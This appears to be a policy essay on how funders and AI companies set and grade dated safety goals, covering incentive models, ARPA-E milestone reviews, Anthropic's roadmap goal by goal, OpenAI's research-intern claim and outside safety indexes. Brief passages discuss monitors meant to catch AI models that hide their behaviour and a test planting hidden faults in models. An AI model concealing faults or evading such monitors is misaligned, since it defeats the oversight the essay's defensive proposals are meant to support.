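If the team works honestly throughout, it finishes about 85 percent of the time.

| Position at the soft deadline | Chance of being there | Chance of finishing from there |
|---|---|---|
| Project complete | 57% | Already finished |
| One breakthrough | 28% | 77% |
| No breakthrough | 15% | 46% |

Random cancellation deters false reports because a project on probation without a breakthrough lasts 8.8 months on average, the same as the hard deadline. A team with no progress that diverts its money gains nothing by lying, because it expects to receive the same amount whether it lies or tells the truth. A team that has made the breakthrough prefers to say so, because it will probably finish within 8.8 months and does not want to risk cancellation before then.

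Instead of holding a lottery every month, the funder can secretly draw one cancellation date when probation starts. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly sets random deadlines, but they note that some funders are vague about the penalty for delay. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, warned researchers that they "risk losing funding" if a progress report is extremely late.

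In the model, a modest amount of paperwork also helps. If a report takes some effort, false claims become less attractive, and many honest teams never have to write one because they finish before the soft deadline. It is also better in the model for the first stage to be somewhat, but not much, harder than the second, which is another reason not to leave all the hard tests until last.

### When the funder can check the first stage

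Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, studies a similar project whose first stage the funder can verify. The funder then needs no lottery and can promise more time to a team that completes this stage by an intermediate date. But the team may be able to solve the whole problem in one step, and splitting the work may slow it down.

Kim finds that stages are worthwhile when the finished project's value is high relative to its running costs. When that value is low, the funder should set a short deadline and let the team tackle the whole problem directly. For values in between, the team should try the staged route first and switch to the direct one as the deadline approaches, because one breakthrough is more likely than two in the time left.

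Kim suggests that staging suits applied research better than basic research, which has a lower immediate return. However, Kim's model includes only the funder's own return. Much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to people who did not pay for it, so a public funder that counts this benefit has more reason to use stages than a company that does not.

### Where the assumptions fail in safety research

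In Green and Taylor's model, everyone knows that the project will eventually succeed if the team keeps working, so a year without a breakthrough is due to bad luck or idleness and isn't evidence against the method. Safety researchers often don't know whether their method can work at all, so a slow year may be a good reason to stop, even if the team worked hard and reported honestly.

The model also assumes that everyone can recognise the finished project. A funder can see that a team has delivered a monitoring tool, but not whether the tool will catch an AI model that hides its behaviour. If the team also judges the final result, it can make false claims about both stages, and the reward at the end no longer gives it a reason to report truthfully.

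Nor does the model allow for setbacks, such as the arrival of a new AI system on which an established safety method stops working.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the funder will actually carry out the cancellation. A private foundation might do so with a small grant, but an AI company could hardly cancel its only project on a dangerous weakness because of a lottery, and the team would know that. Safety researchers may also care about the result itself, so the threat may be less necessary than it is in the model. A funder can still use the milder terms of the contract by guaranteeing an initial period, letting a team admit that it has made no progress without immediately losing its money, and giving a shorter, firmer deadline to a team that says it is nearly done.

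### How ARPA-E uses its milestones

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors negotiate technical milestones with each team and review progress every quarter. The law requires the directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

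ARPA-E's directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. ARPA-E (2024) warns new grantees that its rating is "not always a carbon copy" of their self-assessment.

The National Academies chapter *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* examines the agency's early records. Directors rated 55 percent of project quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. The table below shows what usually followed.

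| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, but ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. All but three of those 25 were red at the end. The agency had no rule to cancel a project after a set number of red quarters. If the odds in the first row also held after two red quarters in a row, cancelling every project at that point would have ended about a third of them just before they improved. The true share could be lower, because a project that stays red for longer may have deeper problems. But a fixed rule would still have cancelled some projects with only a temporary setback, such as a lead researcher's illness.

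More often, directors changed the plan. On average, they extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to budgets, compared with an average award of $2.3 million. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team met one easily, the director might make later ones harder, which risks the ratchet effect.

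Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff chose weaker projects to cut, although the cuts may also have disrupted the work. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of active management lets a funder take bigger risks at the start.

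Goldstein and Kearney's study and the National Academies' review are not independent, because Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the review (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018, *Funding Breakthrough Research*). Neither study compared ARPA-E's projects with a control group of similar projects that had fixed milestones, so neither can show that ARPA-E's flexibility produced better technology.

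The ratings also don't show whether a project turned green because the team caught up or because the director made the milestone easier. ARPA-E's database had no separate entry for edits to an existing milestone and did not systematically record the reasons for changes. An AI safety funder that wants the same freedom to revise milestones should keep the original next to the revised version, with the date of the change and the reason for it. The funder also needs staff who understand the research well enough to tell a flawed method from a temporary setback.

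### When a reward for punctuality slows the work

A team rewarded for finishing on a date it has chosen can choose a late date and work slowly. Records of ordinary projects rarely reveal this, because a padded schedule and an accurate one both end on time. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang tested for it in a laboratory in *Hidden inefficiency* (2022).

In one experiment, 198 people estimated how long they would need to mark every letter S in five tables of S's and 5's, and then did the task. Everyone did this three times and could check the elapsed time on the screen. Some earned up to 20 Australian dollars for an accurate estimate, minus 10 cents for every second they were off. Others received this plus a payment for speed, which was worth 10 dollars for a time of five minutes. One comparison group received the speed payment and a flat fee, and another received only a flat fee. The figures are average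 seconds in the third round.

| Paid for | Estimate | Actual time | Each of the first four tables | Last table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 329 | 343 | 61 | 99 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 | 312 | 58 | 80 |
| Speed only | 277 | 286 | 56 | 63 |
| Neither | 373 | 319 | 62 | 70 |

People who earned money only for accuracy slowed down so that they would finish when they had said they would. As the last column shows, they took about 60 percent longer over the last table than over each of the earlier ones. They also checked the time about five times in the round, compared with about twice for those who earned money for speed as well.

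In the first round, the group rewarded only for accuracy estimated 421 seconds on average, and the group rewarded for both accuracy and speed estimated 294. Lorko and colleagues conclude that adding the speed reward shortened both the estimates and the work without making the estimates less accurate. The average error was larger with both rewards in the third round (42 seconds, against 25) but smaller in the other two rounds.

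Safety programmes should be careful about copying this remedy. The software rejected any table with a mistake, so people could not save time by doing worse work. A team testing an AI model can save time that way, and a reward for speed could lead to rushed approvals like those that may have followed the FDA's deadlines. Lorko and colleagues also suggest judging a schedule against the average time similar projects took, which is safer because it reveals padding without rewarding haste.

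The experiment also shows why an early finish is hard to interpret. Anthropic completed its red-teaming goal almost three months before the date it had set. The team may have been unusually fast, or Anthropic may have set the date too late.

### Tolerating early failure

In exploratory research, penalising an early miss can discourage people from trying anything new, as Gustavo Manso argued formally in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). According to the National Academies' summary, this means in practice that short-term pay for performance and strict termination rules suit work that improves a known method, while the search for a new one needs long time horizons and tolerance for failure.

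A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A team has two years and can produce at most one useful safety result each year. A known method has a 60 percent chance of succeeding in any year. A new method either works every year, with a probability of 45 percent, or never works. If the new method fails in the first year, the team goes back to the known one.

| Choice in the first year | Expected results if funding lasts two years | Expected results if a miss in the first year ends funding |
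|---|---|---|
| Known method | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| New method | 1.23 | 0.90 |

With secure funding, the new method is slightly better over two years because the team can apply what it learns in the first year to the second. This advantage grows if the team can use a successful method for longer. If a first miss ends the project, the known method is better, so a sensible team will choose it and the funder will never find out whether the new method works.

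Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among biomedical scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds researchers for five-year terms, is usually lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops time to wind down their work. The economists compared its researchers with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, which are shorter and more closely tied to a defined project. The institute's researchers published 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work.

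The institute's researchers had more failures as well as more great successes, as one would expect if the funding encouraged risk. But the institute chose them for their promise and supported them generously, and the comparison could not fully separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of tolerating failure. The result also concerns people with excellent records, so it does not show that a funder should give every new safety team five years of money.

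ARPA-E's practice fits this evidence because its directors accept many misses and try to learn from them. There is less reason to tolerate a miss when it shows that the method cannot work. A team should be able to report such a result without harming its reputation, but it does not need another four years to repeat the result.

### Safeguarded AI and funding by phases

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used phases in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to provide mathematical guarantees of safety for AI systems that control things like power grids. ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. In machine learning, it planned to fund several teams briefly while they developed full proposals and then give one organisation £18 million.

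In late 2025, ARIA dropped the large second phase. General-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that ARIA expected more benefit from better mathematical tools that those models could use than from a specialised AI system of its own.

ARIA cancelled the second phase because the reason for it had weakened during the first, so this was neither a hit nor a miss by the teams. Splitting the programme into phases let ARIA change its mind before it had committed most of the money. The cancellation hurt teams that had prepared for the award, and if funders do this often, good researchers may stop applying. A funder can reduce the problem by paying the full cost of the first phase and stating in advance that outside events may end the programme.

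### Anthropic's move from requirements to public goals

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the company could not continue to train or release its more capable models if it missed the safeguard requirements. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above mostly for later, because the company did not yet know what more capable models would need.

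In its February 2026 review, Anthropic counts several successes. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within eight months of the first policy. But the capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

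For levels 4 and 5, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined these levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The roadmap goals belong to the first group, and missing one does not block a release. The company grades its progress publicly and must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to stop development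 if safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic defends this in the policy as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics can answer that every developer could use the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would stop.

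Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued for the change on different grounds, saying that some of the old requirements distorted safety work. For example, a team may spend time proving that a model falls just below a threshold instead of reducing the risk, or it may concentrate on a safeguard that the policy names even after another has become more useful. Anthropic itself acknowledged an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which is an instance of the first. Karnofsky is defending his employer's decision, but the multitask model predicts the same kind of distortion whenever a strong consequence depends on only part of the work.

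Critics reply that a goal binds nobody if missing it has no consequences. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the new version *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics can also point out that the better classifiers, Anthropic's main example of a successful forcing function, were developed when a missing safeguard could stop a launch.

Some pressure remains. Anthropic promises to give the full roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and a redacted version to the public. It also keeps old roadmaps online, so readers can see when it has weakened a goal. Employees may notice changes that outsiders can't, and an AI company that depends on a small number of skilled researchers has to care what they think.

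Anthropic's later decisions support part of each side's argument. No roadmap goal required its training delay or its release pause in autumn 2026, which shows that a company can stop without a binding rule. But Anthropic also decides when to start again, which is what the critics object to.

The dispute is partly about two kinds of work that the old policy treated alike. By 2025, Anthropic knew how to build classifiers against biological misuse, so making a release depend on them was reasonable. Nobody knew how to protect a model from the best state attackers, so requiring it could only stop the company or tempt it to redefine success. Version 3 could have kept a firm requirement for the first kind of work and used public goals for the second. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the level 3 protections, which is stronger than a roadmap goal but does not restore the old rule for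 more dangerous models.

### Choosing a consequence

The consequences for a research team should be separate from the decision to release a model, so that tolerating failed research doesn't lead to releasing unsafe products. A funder can forgive a team whose method failed, but the company should still hold back a model that is safe only if the method works.

For the team itself, the choice depends mainly on whether people know how to reach the result and whether an outsider can check it.

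| Path to the result | Can an outsider check it? | Suitable consequence of a miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Block the release until the team meets the milestone | Classifiers run on every product that uses the model |
| Known | Not without inside access | Give an inspector access, and hold back the next payment until the inspector confirms the result | The team has repaired every severe jailbreak it found |
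| Uncertain | Yes | Fund the work to a soft deadline, then extend, change or end it after a review | An automated attacker beats human experts on secret questions |
| Uncertain | No | Publish what the team tried and learned, and do not penalise an early miss | A new way to find out whether a model is hiding its aims |

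## Judging whether a dated safety goal was met

These consequences follow only after someone decides whether the team met its milestone, and AI companies usually decide that themselves. Outsiders can check many of Anthropic's decisions, because the company publishes a dated log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and an archive of closed goals.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

The table covers every goal since the first roadmap of 19 February 2026. Anthropic judged all the outcomes itself. Claude's Constitution is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

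| Goal, from its first wording | First date | Changes | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished 29 March; no new goal, announced 5 May |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April |
| Secure research environment, phase 1: list the components, estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", physical controls left out |
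| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed at closing | Prototype built |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Framework out by 10 June, declared complete 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One rule reworded in July | Partly done, retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October |
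| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open |
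| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open |

Anthropic could hardly miss some of these goals. Once the data-retention report was finished, it had six weeks either to publish a new goal or to announce that it would not, and it announced that it would not. It can also meet the goal due on 15 January by explaining why it has no proposal. Such a goal can be useful because it makes a company decide by a set date, but meeting it should not count as progress in safety.

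The policy goal was met early or late, depending on which date is used. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported on the finished framework on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. Anthropic marked the goal complete in its log a week after the deadline. The publication date is fairer because the company had promised to share proposals by July.

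It is harder to say whether the framework was good enough. The February wording called for "ambitious" proposals to manage AI risks globally. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends that, in the near term, governments place duties such as testing and disclosure on developers and invest in making society more resilient to attacks. By October, the company thought policymakers might also need to target the pace of AI development, which the framework did not focus on, so it set a new goal for that. A strict grader could have called the first goal partly met.

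The security projects show how a short label can hide an omission. Anthropic's archive lists both projects as "Completed", but in its log the company reports only that it "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the secure research environment. It had put little work into physical controls, such as restrictions on who can enter a building. Phase 1 required only a list of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic made the list and went further by building prototype environments to measure how much they slowed the work, but it reported no estimate of timelines.

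The other security project was supposed to produce "provable inference", a way to prove that a given set of model weights had produced an output. When Anthropic closed the goal, it switched to the broader term "inference verification" because it now saw several ways to get the same assurance. The change may be right, but broadening a goal on the day it is graded leaves readers unsure whether the work would have passed under the original wording.

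### A goal with four parts

The Constitution goal had several parts, and calling the whole goal "met" or "missed" would misdescribe most of them. In the table below, interpretability means the study of what happens inside a model. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model.

| Part | Anthropic's confidence in February | Position in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public text up to date | Moderate | Done |
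| Check a sample of training data against the Constitution | Moderate | Done at first, then no longer routine |
| Use interpretability when assessing models | Moderate | Featured in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly test the arguments that models are safe | High | Done less extensively than intended |

Anthropic fell short most clearly on the part of the goal it had been most confident about. Even the interpretability result is uncertain, because the company had aimed for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and a system card can include interpretability findings that add nothing to what behavioral tests had already shown.

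Anthropic also reworded a rule halfway through. It first promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed this to 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Suppose the company adopted a new Constitution on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May. The public text would be due by 1 April under the old wording and by 30 July under the new one. The old wording was vague enough that Anthropic may always have meant the later date, but the public now has a weaker guarantee.

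The goal's long-term aim, which never had a date, was for models on the market to rarely violate the Constitution egregiously in real use. Since October, the roadmap's alignment section has had the 90-day rule but no dated goal. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

### Comparing old copies

A company's change log shows only the changes the company chose to record, so it helps to compare saved copies of the page too. A copy from 7 June 2026 gives 15 September as one of the two dates for the security projects. On 29 July, Anthropic corrected this to 30 September and called 15 September a typo. The June copy supports that explanation, because the change log on that page already gave 30 September.

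The summaries of the three older goals still open in November are identical in the two copies, but the detailed lists beneath them or the passages that Anthropic redacts could have changed.

In November, Anthropic left some text unchanged that it should have updated. It still listed "upholding Claude's Constitution", a goal it had retired a month earlier, among those it expected to have mostly accomplished by the time AI could automate top research teams. It also still used the term "provable inference".

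Five of the log's 12 entries carry the same date, 19 October. Someone who checked the page on 10 October would have found two security deadlines and the Constitution deadline past, and no results posted for any of them. A company can fix this by posting a status within a few days of each due date, even if the status is "not yet graded".

The rules for the roadmap can also change. They are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which went from version 3.0 in February to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that Anthropic kept its goals out of the policy because they would need frequent updates. The log supports this, so anyone grading the company needs dated copies of both the roadmap and the policy.

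### Does the roadmap show front-loading?

The log has no new goals before October, so eight of the goals in the table presumably date from February. Their deadlines run from April 2026 to July 2027. The next table compares how many of these goals Anthropic had declared complete with how much of the period from 19 February to the last deadline had passed.

| Date | Time passed | Goals complete | Latest completion |
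|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | 8% | 2 of 8 (25%) | Two projects begun |
| 8 July 2026 | 28% | 3 of 8 (38%) | Policy framework |
| 19 October 2026 | 49% | 4 of 8 (50%) | Red-teaming system |

In April, Anthropic had completed a quarter of its roadmap's goals in a twelfth of the scheduled time, but the two completed goals only required it to write a report and begin some projects. The first deadlines for working systems came nine months later. A reader who projected the April pace forward would have expected Anthropic to finish the whole roadmap in August 2026.

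Anthropic deliberately scheduled the preliminary steps first, which was reasonable because a company has to choose a security project before it can finish one. But the early results are little evidence of whether Anthropic will meet the remaining goals, which involve hardening its systems and monitoring its own development work.

Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal 87 days early, although it had called the goal a research problem with uncertain progress. This is evidence against a simple pattern of easy starts and late finishes. However, Anthropic retired the Constitution goal with work left undone. Of the five February goals closed so far, four were completed, and Anthropic graded all five itself. That record is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. The two systems due on 1 January 2027 will be a better test.

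### When a moved date is a warning

In May 2026, Anthropic pushed back the deadline for phase 1 of its secure research environment by four and a half months, extending the phase from 43 days to 181. A project can need more time because it is going badly or because its staff have moved to something more important, and the change in the date alone doesn't show which.

| Evidence | Suggests sound reprioritising | Suggests slippage |
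|---|---|---|
| When the company announces the move | Well before the due date | On or after it |
| Where the staff and money went | To named work | Unstated |
| What happened to that other work | It finished sooner or grew | No visible change |
| The new date | It holds | It moves again |

Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the deadline and said it would put the resources into its broad list of security improvements, where it expected a greater safety benefit. It kept to the new date, which fell within the six months that the February roadmap had allowed for each security project to answer its main questions. The company had therefore given up an ambitious early date but stayed within its original plan.

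The evidence on the other work is weaker. The broad security goal kept its date of 1 July 2027, and Anthropic published no interim figures for it. Anthropic added two areas to the goal in October, but attributed them to its growing use of its own data centres. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the resources moved to this work sped it up. A company that cites a more important project as its reason for moving resources should say what that project will now achieve, and by when.

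Anthropic does seem to have learned something from Phase 1. In May, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The October plan may be narrower than the idea it had doubted, but the result suggests that the project was worth finishing.

### The goal due on 15 December 2026

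The proposal on embedded evaluators was still open on 24 November. Six days later, Amodei published an early outline for AI legislation, with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, so a proposal in mid-December would arrive just in time for the new session.

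Anthropic might count the essay as meeting its goal, as it did with the policy framework it had already published in June. To meet the goal as worded, though, a proposal has to explain how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, not only endorse the idea. It has to cover who funds the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government money would be better. A grader could therefore ask whether the proposal says who would pay into such a pool and who would choose the evaluators.

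### OpenAI's automated researchers

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely at these goals. Both are capability goals, and meeting them could make safety work more urgent.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern stage according to its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

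These statements are compatible because "under human direction" does not limit how much people may help. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, but needs help with 33 of those. Its developer can report a success rate of 60 percent, or of 27 percent without help. The system fits the definition whichever rate is reported, and so would one that needed help every time.

The word "researcher" is vaguer still. It could describe a system that completes month-long projects chosen by people, or one that chooses its own questions and judges the answers. A developer could use the looser meaning to tell investors it had succeeded, and the stricter one to tell a regulator it had not reached a dangerous level of automation. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing, before 2028, a set of projects, the number of hours people may spend helping, and the names of the judges. Its Superalignment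 pledge was hard to check for a similar reason, because it didn't include a way to calculate the promised share of computing power.

### Amodei's aim for interpretability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Judging "most" requires a complete list of what can go wrong inside a model, which nobody has. "Reliably" should also limit false alarms, since a method that flagged every model would miss no problems.

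In October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. This is progress towards the aim, but it describes how often the company uses the method, not how many problems it finds. Anthropic has not declared the aim met, and the roadmap goal on interpretability has been retired without a replacement.

The company could test whether it had met the aim by planting faults in models. One team would train 50 models, each with a different hidden fault, and mix them with 50 sound ones. A second team would examine them using interpretability alone, without knowing which were faulty. It would need to find about 33 of the 50 faults to show that it could detect most faults of this kind, because if it found only 30, the true detection rate could still be below half. A third team would use only ordinary tests, to show whether interpretability adds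 anything. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the aim had been met.

### What outside graders found

The broadest outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathers the evidence, partly by surveying the companies, and an independent panel of experts assigns grades from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

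| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Since the previous edition, four companies' overall grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below 2.3, the value of a C+.

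The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The facts behind the charge against Anthropic are not in doubt, since the company announced the change itself and defended it as a response to competition. In his November essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he concedes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some work since the Index appeared, but outsiders can no longer predict from the written policy when a company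 will stop.

The Index compares companies with the panel's standards, which helps in judging their ambition, but it does not establish whether a particular team met a particular goal on time. A company could meet every goal in its roadmap and still deserve an F on the Index if the goals were trivial. It could also miss several difficult goals and still be the safest in its field.

To judge whether a company met a dated safety goal, a grader needs access inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio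 has less access and needs approval to publish. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully met in practice, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect.

METR's main task is to assess risks, and none of the roadmap verdicts so far came from an outside grader. Anthropic's annual report on its public mission, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), is also a self-assessment. It closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is not an outsider because it helps oversee the company.

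### A checklist for grading a goal

1. Frozen wording. Save the first public text and its date in an archive that the company does not control. Grade the result against that text as well as the latest one.
2. A test named in advance. Split the goal into parts and write down what would count as a pass for each. Label any part that the company can meet by announcing a decision.
3. Published evidence. Readers need the method, the results and the failures. If security requires redactions, someone independent should confirm that they don't hide the answer.
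4. An outside grader. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which holds that evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. A company that chooses its own grader should at least publish the terms.
5. A dated change log. Record separately when the team finished the work, when the company published it and when it declared the goal met. Post a status within a week of every due date.
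6. A reason for each change. Give it before the due date if possible, and name the work that will benefit.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The same approach suits dated goals, because a company that declares a goal met is claiming that it met each part of the goal.

For example, Anthropic wants "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for threats. That wording has no pass mark. An outside grader could use this one, with illustrative numbers:

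| Part | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The grader picks 100 activities at random from a list of critical work and looks for their records | All 100 have complete records |
| Detection | The grader secretly stages 20 incidents, such as an employee copying model weights without permission | The system flags at least 17 within a day |
| False alarms | Staff log the time they spend on harmless alerts for a month | No more than a limit set beforehand |

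If all 100 activities have records, the rule of three puts the share of missing records below about 3 percent. A system that detects 95 percent of such incidents would pass the detection test 98 percent of the time, while one that detects 70 percent would pass 11 percent of the time. The grader would also need to get the list of critical work from someone other than the team that keeps the records, because an activity missing from both the list and the records would never appear in the sample.
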